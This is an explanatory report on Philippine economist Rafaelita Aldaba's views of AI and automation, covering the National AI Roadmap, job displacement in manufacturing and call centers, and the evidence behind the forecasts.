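# Rafaelita Aldaba on AI, automation risk and workforce readiness in the Philippines

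## Rafaelita Aldaba and her part in Philippine AI policy

Rafaelita Aldaba is a Philippine economist who, as an undersecretary in the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), helped lead the country's first national AI strategy. She expects AI to take over routine work and believes low-skilled workers with little schooling have the most to lose. But she argues that rejecting AI would hurt the Philippines more than adopting it, because firms that fall behind lose their markets to more productive rivals. In her view, whether workers benefit depends on training.

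Two industries make the argument important. The first is electronics. Electrical machinery made up 49 percent of the country's goods exports on average from 2020 to 2023, according to *Philippine industrial policy journey* (Aldaba, 2024). The second is information technology and business process management (IT-BPM), the Philippine name for the outsourcing industry, most of which is call centers. Older writing calls it business process outsourcing (BPO). Aldaba's remedy for workers in both industries is reskilling and upskilling, which she usually mentions together. Reskilling is training for a different job, while upskilling is training to do more in the present one.

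### From trade research to government

Aldaba was a research economist before she was an official, and her studies of trade explain much of what she later said about AI. Using data on Philippine firms from 1996 to 2006, she found that when the government cut tariffs, less efficient firms shrank or closed while more productive ones grew. In a later study of the same data, she linked trade to innovation. Lower tariffs brought more competitors into the market, and this competition cut profits and raised the productivity a firm needed to survive, so the firms that remained were those that innovated faster.

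After more than two decades of liberalization, competition and productivity growth in the Philippines remained weak. Aldaba attributed this to barriers that kept new firms out and to poor infrastructure and institutions. Firms facing little competition had little reason to buy new technology, so she wanted the government to keep markets open and also help firms modernize through skills, finance and links to multinational companies. She takes a similar view of AI, though the evidence behind it is about tariffs and firms. That evidence supports the claim that unproductive firms tend to disappear under competition, but it does not show what happened to the workers who left them.

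By June 2019 Aldaba was the DTI's undersecretary for competitiveness and innovation, a post just below secretary. She still held that post in July 2024. By 11 June 2025 she had moved to the Department of Education as a strategic adviser, according to her slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Transformation* (2025).

### The industrial strategy behind her proposals

Philippine governments had tried to steer industry several times before, mostly without success. From the 1950s they protected manufacturers with import barriers, which came to shelter established firms from competition. In 1979 the government announced eleven major industrial projects, most of which never took off. A 1998 plan for sixteen priority industries failed because of a change of administration and the Asian financial crisis. In 2012 the DTI tried again, this time asking companies and other groups, industry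 by industry, what held them back. Their answers included costly power, expensive domestic shipping, red tape and a shortage of skilled workers.

The DTI built on those answers in 2016 with the Inclusive Innovation Industrial Strategy, or i3S, which included human resource development as one of its five pillars. Aldaba described the strategy's aims at a seminar in Singapore on 27 June 2019, according to a summary by the host, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (2019). The DTI wanted to remove obstacles to growth, link manufacturing with farming and services, and strengthen domestic suppliers so that Philippine firms could take a larger part in international production. It also wanted a network of institutions to support new companies.

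Aldaba places innovation at the center of i3S for two reasons. The first, drawn from her research, is that firms in an open economy must keep raising their productivity to survive, and they do so through innovation. The second is that new production technology was arriving just as the Philippines was trying to restart its stalled industrialization. She argues that latecomers need not invent such technology because they can adopt it quickly or adapt it to local conditions. By 2024, i3S had evolved into what the DTI called a science, technology and innovation-driven strategy, with reskilling and upskilling still among its main lines of work.

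The first three industrial revolutions brought steam power, then electricity and the assembly line, then automation by electronics and computers. The fourth, also called Industry 4.0, connects the machines. Sensors on the equipment send data to software (increasingly AI), which analyzes it so that the equipment can report its condition or adjust in real time. For example, the system can alert a technician that a motor is showing signs of wear before it breaks down. In 2019 Aldaba told her Singapore audience that most Philippine industries were still moving from the second revolution to the third.

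She found support for her diagnosis in a 2018 World Economic Forum report that rated countries on their readiness for the future of production. The Forum classed the Philippines as a "legacy" country, meaning that it has a strong production base today but weak drivers of future production, such as skills and technology. It advised such countries to reskill and upskill their workers, upgrade their technology and foster innovation, which is nearly the same as Aldaba's own program.

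The first half of the rating deserves some caution. According to Aldaba's 2024 article, manufacturing fell from 22.3 percent of Philippine GDP in 2001–2005 to 18.6 percent in 2021–2023, and in the later period it employed only 7.8 percent of workers. The country trailed South Korea, Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam and Indonesia on both measures.

### The National AI Roadmap

AI became a separate project in July 2019, when Aldaba announced at a presidential palace briefing that seven agencies would form a task force to draft a roadmap. Parrocha, in *Gov’t crafting AI road map to improve PH productivity*, lists the members as the DTI, the departments of agriculture, science, information technology and education, the Commission on Higher Education and the national planning agency. Aldaba said a few people had already written a very broad draft, which the task force would refine. She urged her listeners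 to embrace the new technologies. She also called for changes to education and training, with more emphasis on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so that the shift would leave no person, small firm or region behind.

The DTI launched the National AI Roadmap on 5 May 2021. According to its newsletter (DTI, 2021), the framework has two pillars: implementation, which means using AI in business, government and communities, and innovation, which means the technical advances that will give the country more capacity later. Under these pillars, the roadmap sets out four dimensions and seven imperatives. The DTI kept the seven imperatives, with some rewording, when it revised the roadmap in 2024.

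| Dimension | Imperatives in 2021 | Counterparts in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Digitalization and infrastructure | Build a robust networked environment; improve access to data and the value drawn from it | Much the same |
| Workforce development | Nurture future AI talent; upskill and reskill the workforce | Adds the transformation of education |
| Regulation | Develop an "AI economy conscience" | An AI ecosystem that puts ethics first |
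| Research and development | Accelerate innovation with AI; master AI and push its boundaries | Much the same |

Two of the seven imperatives concern workers. One, nurturing talent, is about future specialists. The other, upskilling and reskilling, could reach anyone already in a job, including the clerks and machine operators whose work Aldaba considered most at risk.

Version 2.0 followed on 3 July 2024, with support from the Asian Development Bank. The DTI (2024) added generative AI, which had barely figured in public debate when the first version came out, and expanded the coverage of ethics and governance. Officials named the obstacles they had met since 2021: too few practical uses of AI, too few people and too little equipment in industry, firms that struggled to plan their use of data, and uncertainty about regulation. They set a target of raising national research and development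 spending from 0.30 percent of GDP to the 1 percent that UNESCO recommends. On the same day, the DTI opened a Center for AI Research, which Aldaba had championed.

The DTI offered workers nothing so definite. It called upskilling and reskilling a top priority but justified them by citing the growing demand for professionals in AI and data science. Most people who answer phones or tend machines will not become data scientists, so a program built around that demand would miss many of the workers Aldaba worried about.

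### The 92 billion dollar forecast

At the 2021 launch, the trade secretary, Ramon Lopez, said that AI could raise Philippine GDP by 12 percent, or about 92 billion dollars, by 2030. The DTI's newsletter gives no source for the figure, which comes from a 2020 study of Southeast Asia by EDBI, a Singaporean investment firm, and the consultancy Kearney. Since 92 billion dollars is 12 percent of about 770 billion, the percentage refers to the GDP projected for 2030, not the smaller GDP of 2021.

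Other forecasts were lower. Aldaba's 2025 slides gave a figure of 79.3 billion dollars for generative AI, which she credited to Microsoft and KPMG. The national planning agency, NEDA, cited a 2023 study by Google and the consultancy Access Partnership, which put the gain from AI and digital skills at 2.8 trillion pesos a year by 2030, or roughly 50 billion dollars. The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. They also come from companies that sell AI, advise on it or invest in technology. It seems fair to treat them as estimates of what widespread adoption might be worth if it went well. None of the three totals shows how much of the gain would reach wages or how many jobs would be lost.

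### Who leads AI strategy now

The DTI no longer leads Philippine AI policy. On 30 April 2025 Renato Solidum, secretary of the Department of Science and Technology (DOST), proposed a National AI Strategy drawn up by his department. It covers work on infrastructure, workforce, innovation, ethics and deployment to 2028. The DOST (2025) listed the DTI as one of eight institutions involved. In February 2026 the DOST opened a national center for AI research and innovation, which DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes* (2026) describes as a way to keep projects from depending on temporary funding and particular teams.

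In September 2026 the information technology department launched an eight-year plan for AI infrastructure, estimated to cost 34.4 billion dollars in public and private money, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026). A council of business leaders that advises the president asked for a task force to carry out the country's strategy, which its convenor pointed out was already in place, as Esguerra reported in *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*.

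President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. settled who leads AI policy, at least on paper, on 12 November 2026, when he issued Executive Order 131 creating a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to him. The executive secretary, who runs the president's office, is chair, and the secretary for economic planning is vice chair, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). Aldaba's old department holds neither position, and her ideas on training now depend on agencies she never ran.

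### How her emphasis moved, and where she speaks for herself

In 2019 Aldaba talked mainly about manufacturing, including connected machines, domestic suppliers and the sector's need to catch up. AI was one technology among several. From 2021 to 2024 it became the center of her public work, and her examples spread to farming, health care and outsourcing. By June 2025 she also wanted schools to teach data literacy, computational thinking and AI ethics, and teachers to learn to use AI tools. She proposed computing facilities, funded jointly by government and business, where startups, universities and small firms could share the expensive processors that AI requires. Her models were India's planned pool of 10,000 such processors and South Korea's public store of training data. She called for upskilling throughout. Her new attention to schools makes sense given her move to the education department,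 but it also means a longer wait for results, since a pupil who starts on a new curriculum in 2025 may not look for work for a decade.

Some of her statements are official and others are personal. She spoke for the government as an undersecretary at the 2021 launch, while her 2024 article carries a note that the views are her own and do not represent the official position of the DTI. The speech and the article still overlap heavily. Both describe AI as a chance to build on the country's "existing comparative advantage especially in the global IT-BPM sector", in almost identical sentences.

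Aldaba's launch remarks and her signed article differ most clearly on job losses. She spoke only of opportunity in the remarks that the DTI published, but in the article she writes that "many jobs will be lost as a result of automation" and explains the economic reasons why new hiring might make up for them.

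## How automation removes and creates jobs in manufacturing

When a machine takes over a task, the person who did it may lose the job. Aldaba calls this the displacement effect and starts her account of automation with it. She told a meeting of economists in November 2019 that new technology would raise productivity but might replace workers, according to the Philippine Economic Society's *Trade department lays out plans for onset of advanced manufacturing* (2019).

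In her 2024 article in The Philippine Review of Economics, Aldaba describes two ways in which automation also creates jobs. The first is the income effect. Automation lowers costs, so firms can cut their prices. Buyers can then spend what they save on more goods and services, and firms hire people to meet the extra demand. The second is the emergence of new tasks that did not exist before the technology and in which people have the advantage over machines. She calls this the innovation effect in her slides for *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines*.

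Aldaba thinks the future of work depends on the balance between technology that replaces workers and technology that augments them, making them more productive while keeping them in their jobs. In her slides, she also concludes that government should favor technology that augments workers.

### An invented example

Suppose a factory employs 100 workers to make 100 units a month. New machines cut the labor needed for each unit from one worker to 0.6. The factory then lowers its price, and its sales rise by 40 percent.

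| Stage | Units made | Workers per unit | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Displacement effect | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Sales rise by 40 percent | 140 | 0.6 | 84 |
| New tasks add 16 jobs | 140 | 0.6, plus 16 in new tasks | 100 |

Employment recovers only if new tasks, such as maintaining the machines or analyzing their data, add 16 jobs. Without them, sales would have to rise by two thirds, to about 167 units, which is a lot to expect from a price cut. If wages were half the cost of each unit and the machines were free, using 40 percent less labor would lower the cost by 20 percent. If the price fell by 20 percent too, sales would grow by 40 percent only if demand rose by 2 percent for every 1 percent cut in price. Employment would fully recover without new tasks only if demand rose by more than 3 percent for every 1 percent cut.

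The arithmetic also leaves out who gets the new jobs and when. The 40 people who lose their jobs may be assemblers, while the 16 new jobs go to engineers who never worked there. The machines might arrive in a month and the extra sales in three years, and the assemblers need an income in between. The extra sales may come at the expense of a rival factory, whose workers then lose their jobs. The owner might also keep the price the same and take the savings as profit.

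Exports further complicate the income effect. Philippine electronics factories sell largely to foreign buyers, so when they cut prices, much of the savings goes abroad. The factories may still win orders and hire, but some of the wider spending that Aldaba describes would create jobs in other countries.

### Whether demand has made up for lost jobs

Yasuyuki Sawada, then chief economist of the Asian Development Bank, gave an optimistic estimate at a 2018 policy conference. He said that in 12 developing Asian economies between 2005 and 2015, higher productivity would have removed 101 million jobs a year if output had stayed the same, but rising demand added 134 million a year. His estimate appears in the conference proceedings, the Philippine Institute for Development Studies' *Harnessing the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019).

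This evidence for the income effect is weaker than it looks, because demand in Asia grew for many reasons in those years and Sawada's totals do not measure how much of the growth came from automation lowering prices.

Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues (2025) come closer to a test in *Future Jobs*, a World Bank book. They compared local areas in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam to see whether employment grew more where local industries were adopting robots. A booming industry might both hire people and buy robots, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each area's robot adoption from adoption by the same industries across 54 countries.

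They found that employment and average wages rose more in areas with greater exposure to robots. Most of the gain went to workers with tertiary education, while hourly wages fell for people with primary schooling or less. The World Bank's *New technologies have boosted employment in East Asia and Pacific* (2025) gives regional totals of 2 million new jobs for skilled workers and 1.4 million low-skilled workers displaced in 2018–2022. The book's chapter on robots gives a lower figure of 1.67 million jobs created, which counts only workers with tertiary education in the five countries.

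These results support both parts of Aldaba's position. Robots seem to have created more jobs than they removed, and the least educated workers did worst. But a net gain of 600,000 jobs does little to help the 1.4 million people who were displaced, some of whom moved into informal work. The findings may also reflect neighboring countries more than the Philippines, which still has few robots.

### What machines could do

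Aldaba relies on two studies for the possible scale of job displacement. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in 2017 that 48 percent of work activities in the Philippines could be automated, the equivalent of 18.2 million jobs. Agriculture accounted for 6 million, retail for 3.4 million and manufacturing for 2.4 million. In her slides, Aldaba describes the 2.4 million as 61 percent of manufacturing employment.

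In 2019, Francisco and colleagues estimated the probability of automation in each sector. They put manufacturing at 65 percent, below finance and insurance at 79 percent and construction at 76 percent. Farming, forestry and fishing together had the highest probability, while education had only 15 percent.

Both studies estimate what technology can do, not how many workers will be laid off. McKinsey's figure is based on work activities, and most jobs combine several of them. If a machine can do half the work of each of two employees, that adds up to one job, but the employer might keep both people and give them other work. Similarly, a probability of 65 percent does not mean that 65 percent of factory workers will lose their jobs by some date.

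Farming ranks highest in potential for automation, but adoption can lag far behind. In an assessment that Aldaba presented in 2025, only one in ten cacao and coffee farmers used mechanized technology. The others still worked mostly with manual equipment, although machines for much of the work had long been available.

### Why low wages slow automation

A factory owner must also decide whether a machine is worth buying. One measure is the payback period, the time the savings take to cover the purchase price. Where wages are low, replacing a worker saves little, so the payback period is long.

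Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said at the 2018 conference that, at average manufacturing wages, an industrial robot paid for itself in one year in the United States and in 30 years in the Philippines. A robot may well wear out before then, and few lenders would wait that long to be repaid.

The 30-year figure is an average, and robots vary in price. Arias and colleagues estimate that in poorer countries robots are profitable only in industries that can use cheap, basic ones, such as rubber and plastics. Car factories need the most expensive kind. Philippine firms' purchases roughly fit this estimate. Rubber and plastics accounted for 72.5 percent of the country's robots in 2022, although electronics dominates its exports.

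Low wages therefore slow automation, but not permanently, because wages rise as a country develops and robots may become cheaper. Firms also buy robots to improve quality, which matters to an electronics maker whose customers demand precision. The calculation covers only industrial robots. Software that schedules production or inspects photographs of parts can cost far less, so low wages may do less to protect the people who do that work.

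### The 2019 survey of factories

In 2019 the DTI emailed questionnaires to 1,276 Philippine manufacturers to find out how much technology they were using, and 144 replied. It scored those that replied on eight aspects of production, including scheduling, maintenance and cybersecurity, and sorted them into five levels.

Firms at the bottom level do everything by hand. Those rated very low use spreadsheets, and those rated low have a stand-alone database and older software. Firms rated high have a manufacturing execution system, software that tracks and controls production on the factory floor. Firms at the top level add technologies such as connected sensors, machine learning and robots. Aldaba's 2024 article gives the results for 140 firms by size.

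| Level of technology | Micro firms | Small firms | Medium firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Very low | 14 | 28 | 8 | 8 | 58 |
| Low | 4 | 18 | 8 | 21 | 51 |
| High | 0 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Very high | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| All levels | 22 | 53 | 17 | 48 | 140 |

Of the 140 firms, 115 (82 percent) rated low or below. Even among the 48 large firms, 29 did. Only seven firms had reached the top level.

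Of the firms surveyed, 58 percent had no production equipment connected to a network, and 44 percent had no maintenance system and made repairs only when something went wrong. In her 2025 slides, Aldaba listed predictive maintenance as a use for generative AI in manufacturing. A factory needs data from its machines to predict when they will fail, and most of the surveyed firms were not collecting it over a network.

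The response rate was only 11 percent, so the results may not represent Philippine manufacturing. Firms interested in technology were probably more likely to answer. About seven in ten of the micro enterprises said they were familiar with Industry 4.0, a surprisingly high share given that 18 of the 22 in the table ran on paper or spreadsheets. Large companies also make up a third of the table, far above their share of the country's factories. Both biases would make manufacturing look more advanced than it was.

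The survey's age is a bigger problem. Aldaba was still showing it in June 2025, when it was six years old. It predates generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and the pandemic, which she says sped up the adoption of digital technology. The survey is still useful for showing where factories started, but it cannot show how many use AI today.

Few newer figures are available. The Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a state think tank, found that 14.9 percent of firms used AI tools, mostly large companies in cities, according to the Manila Bulletin's *As local businesses lag behind in AI adoption, PIDS urges comprehensive strategy* (2025). The Manila Bulletin's *Digital divide, lack of awareness hinder AI integration in Philippine businesses* shows that this figure is for 2021. In June 2026, SunStar's *Workers embrace AI faster than firms, exposing gaps* (2026) put formal adoption at about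 15 percent of companies, which is so close to the 2021 figure that it may be the same one repeated. Neither figure covers factories separately.

The labor department has found that AI is becoming more common in manufacturing, outsourcing and banking. Six percent of the firms it surveyed linked workforce reductions to AI, according to SunStar's *PH lagging in AI workforce readiness*. That suggests such reductions were not yet widespread, though the figure is a share of firms, not workers, and covers more than manufacturing.

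### Protecting jobs or protecting firms

The survey shows a tension in Aldaba's argument. A factory that keeps its old methods also keeps its workers, at least for now, but by her reasoning it may then lose customers to more productive rivals. In the invented example, automation at first eliminates 40 of 100 jobs, while closing the factory would eliminate all 100.

Slow adoption has not produced a boom in factory jobs. Manufacturing's share of Philippine employment barely changed between 2008 and 2019, averaging 8.4 percent at the start and 8.6 percent at the end, and then fell during the pandemic. DEPDev (2025), the government's economic planning department, reported that industry and manufacturing missed their 2024 targets for productivity and job creation, which it attributed partly to moderate growth in manufacturing output.

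Vietnam's use of robots has surged since the early 2010s, and it is the only one of the countries Aldaba compares where manufacturing's share of employment rose throughout 2000–2022. Robots may explain only part of this rise, because Vietnam also signed trade agreements, sought foreign investment and gained business from the trade dispute between China and the United States. Still, its experience makes it hard to argue that a country must avoid robots to keep its factory jobs.

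Much of the tension also depends on which technology a factory adopts. At Philippine wages, manual assembly may be cheaper than using robots, so a firm that doesn't buy them is not necessarily falling behind. There is less reason to keep tracking production on paper. Switching to software might eliminate a few clerical jobs, but most assemblers would keep theirs, and it could help the firm keep its orders. In the survey, firms named finance, market conditions and poor digital infrastructure as the barriers to new technology. A planned Industry 4.0 pilot factory, where small firms could try out equipment, would not directly address any of these.

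### A smart factory and a bank

Aldaba's main example of successful automation is Ionics, a Filipino company that makes electronics for other firms. Before the pandemic, it invested in a smart factory with connected machines, which staff monitor through a digital twin, a software model of the plant. On one production line, Ionics cut the number of workers by 90 percent while output doubled. It also increased its engineering and computer science staff by 200 percent, and its profitability rose by 10 to 20 percent. The company told her the pandemic would have hurt it far more without the smart factory.

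Each worker left on that line was producing 20 times as much as before, so labor per unit had fallen by 95 percent, compared with 40 percent in the invented example. For sales alone to restore the lost jobs, they would have had to grow twentyfold, which was not plausible.

New tasks might have created enough jobs to replace those lost, but Aldaba gives percentages without headcounts. If the line had employed 100 people, Ionics would have had to start with 45 engineers and computer scientists for a 200 percent increase to replace the 90 jobs lost. Even then, the new jobs would have required a different education. Aldaba does not report whether Ionics moved the production workers to other lines, retrained them or let them go.

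Aldaba's second case is UnionBank, which opened a digital branch called The ARK that has no tellers and handles transactions without paper. She says the bank closed no branches and retrained its tellers as marketing ambassadors. It also hired people with backgrounds in telecommunications, technology and data analytics.

Aldaba hopes for this outcome, but the example comes from a bank and might be hard to copy in a factory. The tellers already knew the customers and the products, so the bank had a related job to offer them. An assembler whose line is automated may have no related job to move into. Aldaba also does not say how many tellers the bank retrained, how many stayed or what they earned afterwards.

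The two cases show that a Philippine company can automate and do well, and at least one of the companies says it kept its displaced staff. But Aldaba chose the cases because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often this happens. Such a selection would leave out firms that spent heavily on machines and failed, or that automated and dismissed workers.

### Her advice on semi-automation

At the 2018 conference where she presented i3S, Aldaba recommended automating more gradually than Ionics had. In the short run, she wanted a balance between semi-automation and labor-intensive work, with people working alongside machines. She pointed out that assembly and some inspection in the car industry still needed many workers. She also wanted to develop metal casting, forging and machining, and to support labor-intensive industries such as furniture, garments and shipbuilding.

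This is sensible advice for a country where a robot takes 30 years to pay for itself, and it costs little to follow because full automation would often lose money. But Aldaba did not say when the short run ends, either by giving a date or by setting a test, such as a wage level at which factories should automate further. Arias and colleagues found that as labor costs rise, robot adoption increases faster in electrical equipment than in manufacturing generally, so the balance she wanted may be hardest to keep in industries close to the one the Philippines depends on most.

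Aldaba was still arguing for augmentation in 2023, when she said that new technology was meant to make workers more productive, not displace them, according to the Manila Bulletin's *DTI calls for workforce upskilling, digitalization* (2023). But companies choose the machines, and they will usually replace workers if that is more profitable. A government that wants companies to choose differently has to change how much replacing workers costs them.

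Taxes are one way to do this. The Philippines' CREATE Act, which Aldaba wants to align with industrial policy, gives firms extra deductions for labor and training, which make workers cheaper to employ, and for depreciation, which makes machines cheaper to own. The World Bank has urged governments in the region to reconsider tax policies that inadvertently encourage too much automation. In her slides, Aldaba sets the goal of favoring technology that augments labor but proposes no specific measure to achieve it.

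Officials would also struggle to tell the two kinds of technology apart. At Ionics, the same investment removed most of the workers on a production line as the engineering and computing staff tripled. To decide whether to subsidize it, officials would have needed headcounts, which Aldaba's account does not give.

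## Call centers and outsourcing under pressure from AI

Low wages have slowed the spread of robots in Philippine factories but may protect call center workers less, since one software system can serve many callers at once.

In 2024 the Philippine IT-BPM industry employed 1.8 million people and earned 38 billion dollars, equal to 8.2 percent of GDP, according to AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Contact centers, which handle email and chat as well as calls, brought in 83 percent of the revenue and provided 89 percent of the jobs.

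### What Aldaba has said about outsourcing

In her 2018 slides, *Industry 4.0*, Aldaba warned that new technology could "put at risk the viability of low cost manufacturing & services exports". She described IT-BPM as strong in voice calls and wanted it to move into knowledge process outsourcing, which requires specialist training. Her examples included data analytics, engineering services, legal work, health information management and game development.

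By 2021 she sounded more hopeful. The DTI reported that she said at the launch of the National AI Roadmap that success in AI would be the country's biggest development since the rise of outsourcing. She presented AI as something the Philippines could sell, building on its outsourcing industry.

In slides from June 2025, Aldaba wrote that automation would reduce errors and free people in outsourcing for tasks that require creativity and judgment. She also wrote that many clerical and secretarial roles will probably decline quickly. These two points are hard to reconcile for call centers, because the Philippine labor force survey counts most agents as clerks. Cucio and Hennig (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that 73 percent of workers in the survey category that includes call centers are "contact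 center information clerks".

Beyond these remarks, Aldaba has said little in public about call center jobs. In her 2020 slides on the AI strategy, she counted the jobs at risk in farming, retail and manufacturing but gave no figure for call centers. Her nearest example is UnionBank, which retrained its tellers. UnionBank could decide for itself to keep them, but a call center works under contract for a client, usually an American company, and the client can move the work elsewhere or hand it to software.

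Ramon Lopez, then the trade secretary, relayed a much starker warning. He told reporters that some people expected the industry, which then had about 1.3 million jobs, to lay off about half of its workers, according to BusinessMirror. He proposed retraining as the answer.

### What software takes over in a call center

*The Philippine call center industry and its AI future* explains that the industry favors having AI answer simple queries while agents concentrate on complicated ones. For example, a chatbot can tell a customer when a parcel will arrive without involving an agent, but a disputed bill is more likely to reach a person.

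When a query does reach an agent, an AI assistant can suggest what to say. After the call, software writes the summary and records the customer's feedback, both of which Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* lists among the tasks that AI systems now do faster than people. Trainers also use AI-generated videos for lessons they once had to give themselves.

Software has also taken over much of the work of checking calls. Quality analysts used to review recordings and help agents improve. An AI system can now score an agent's words, tone of voice and solution to the customer's problem far faster than any analyst. Ivan Peregrina, a former quality analyst in the Philippines, said AI replaced more than 70 analysts, including him and two supervisors, according to Hiru News.

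William Yu, chief technology officer of the software company Novare Technologies, estimated at a recent forum that about 25 percent of call center activities were already automated. Like the factory estimates, this figure is a share of tasks, not jobs.

People are expected to keep the work that needs empathy. One agent told Davao Today that customers reporting a bad experience do not feel helped by a machine. However, before the pandemic the industry took comfort in the belief that AI could not solve problems, show empathy or hold a conversation in English, and Cucio and Hennig describe a significant shift in that view since then.

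Agentic AI systems, which make decisions and handle complex requests with little supervision, may again change which work is left to people. Emmanuel Lallana, a digital governance advocate at the University of the Philippines, thinks they could eliminate call center agents' jobs if they live up to their potential. Salesforce, an American software company, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles.

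### Why beginners may lose out first

AI can make call center agents more productive and still leave fewer openings for new ones. The best-known evidence on productivity is a 2023 study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. An AI assistant raised their output per hour by 14 percent on average, with the largest gains among beginners and little gain among experienced agents.

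A hypothetical call center with 1,000 agents, each handling 50 queries a day, answers 50,000 queries daily. If a chatbot handles a fifth of them, 40,000 remain for the agents. If an AI assistant then raises each agent's output by 14 percent, to 57 queries, the center needs only about 700 agents. Total queries would have to rise by more than 42 percent to keep all 1,000 busy. The real reduction in staff would probably be smaller, because the queries left to agents are harder and take longer.

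The center might not have to dismiss anyone. If 30 percent of its agents quit in a year, it could get down to 700 by not replacing them. Those who stayed would be more productive, as Aldaba expects, but 300 people who would have started their careers there would need to look elsewhere, and they would not appear in any count of displaced workers.

Contact centers in the Philippines use AI to train agents faster and reduce turnover, according to a November 2025 World Bank case study described in the Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). Lower turnover also means fewer vacancies. But a tool that helps beginners most could make firms more willing to hire people without experience. The industry's published headcounts do not separate beginners from other staff, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

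### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

People have predicted heavy job losses in Philippine outsourcing for years. In 2017 the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that 89 percent of the industry's workers faced a high risk of automation, but employment kept growing.

A 2021 Asian Development Bank study, which included a survey of employers, was more accurate. It projected that automation would remove about a quarter of the jobs in outsourcing and electronics, but that new jobs would more than offset the loss in both. According to *Key PH sectors ready for automation*, 63 percent of the outsourcing firms expected the new technology to raise their productivity by more than 25 percent by 2025.

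Employment grew, as the bank predicted, which supports Aldaba's view that new demand and new tasks can make up for displacement. But total employment cannot show whether a quarter of the old jobs disappeared. The study also came out almost two years before ChatGPT, so it offers little guidance on software that can hold a conversation.

### Which jobs AI is likely to help or replace

Cucio and Hennig used two scores to try to separate the jobs that AI might improve from those it might eliminate. Exposure measures how much the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do, based on ten applications such as reading comprehension and speech recognition. Complementarity measures how likely AI is to help workers rather than replace them, based on six features of the job, including how much responsibility it carries, how serious mistakes would be and how routine the work is.

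They then matched the scores to workers in the October 2022 labor force survey, which covers 436 occupations. A job counts as high on either score if it is above the median for that score.

| Group | Share of workers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | 22 percent | Managers, teachers, lawyers, civil engineers |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 14 percent | Customer service representatives, telemarketers, accountants, secretaries |
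| Low exposure | 64 percent | Farmworkers, construction laborers, cleaners, waiters |

About 36 percent of workers are highly exposed to AI, and 61 percent of those have jobs in which it is more likely to help. Outsourcing has a higher proportion of its jobs in the group most at risk than any other sector. But it employs only about 3 percent of the workforce, so most people in that group work elsewhere, including in government offices.

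Because the cutoff is a median, the 14 percent reflects how jobs rank against each other. It is not a forecast of layoffs, and the method does not measure how capable AI must be before an employer replaces anyone. The method also treats each job as involving the same tasks in the Philippines as in the United States. Cucio and Hennig think this makes their estimate conservative, since jobs in developing countries tend to be more routine.

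Gonzalo Varela, a World Bank economist, said that 35 to 37 percent of Philippine jobs were at risk of displacement, according to People Matters' *World Bank flags AI threat to Philippine jobs*. The IMF paper's estimate of exposure, 36 percent, falls within that range, so Varela's figure may also measure exposure, in which case "displacement" is too strong a word. In 2026 the ILO estimated that 27.7 percent of employment, or about 12.7 million jobs, was potentially exposed to generative AI.

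Aldaba's 2025 slides appear to overstate how many jobs in low-income countries are exposed to AI. Citing the IMF, she put exposure at 40 percent of jobs in emerging markets and 60 percent in both advanced economies and low-income countries. The IMF's 2024 global study, by Cazzaniga and colleagues, gave 26 percent for low-income countries. The lower figure makes more sense because poor countries have more of the farm and manual work that generative AI cannot do. The error matters little for the Philippines, a middle-income country.

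### Low-skilled work and routine work

In her 2018 slides, Aldaba describes "low-skilled, low-educated & routinized jobs" as the most vulnerable to new technology. She treats these traits as going together, as they often do in factories. Robots in Southeast Asia have mostly displaced workers with little schooling.

Cucio and Hennig found that the Filipinos most exposed to generative AI are college-educated, young, urban, female and well paid. Accountants are in the group most at risk, while janitors have low exposure. Call center workers are not badly paid by local standards either. Their wages start at about 15,000 pesos a month (Rogelberg 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*), or roughly 680 pesos a day over 22 working days. In the 2022 survey, anyone who earned more than 700 pesos a day was in the top fifth. The figures are a few years apart,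 but they suggest that even a new agent earns more than most Filipino employees.

Exposure alone doesn't make workers vulnerable, though. Many of the same educated workers have jobs with high complementarity, so AI may raise their pay. Aldaba's premise still holds for routine work, because routine lowers a job's complementarity score. A training policy that used low schooling to identify people at risk would select janitors over accountants, even though accountants are more at risk.

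### Jobs are growing more slowly than planned

So far, outsourcing has kept adding workers. The contact center workforce reached 1.68 million in June 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*), up from about 1.6 million in the World Bank's case study. Concentrix, a large call center company, has announced a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs.

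Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made energy from coal cheaper. Slok argues that AI has likewise made customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. This is close to the income effect that Aldaba describes.

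Slok's supporting evidence is mixed. He cites the fall in Philippine unemployment from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and Cucio and Hennig give a rate of 4.0 percent for April 2024, so unemployment seems to have risen since then. Outsourcing also employs too few people for the national rate to be a good measure of how the industry is doing. The industry's own headcount is better evidence. It has grown, though that doesn't show how much faster it would have grown without AI.

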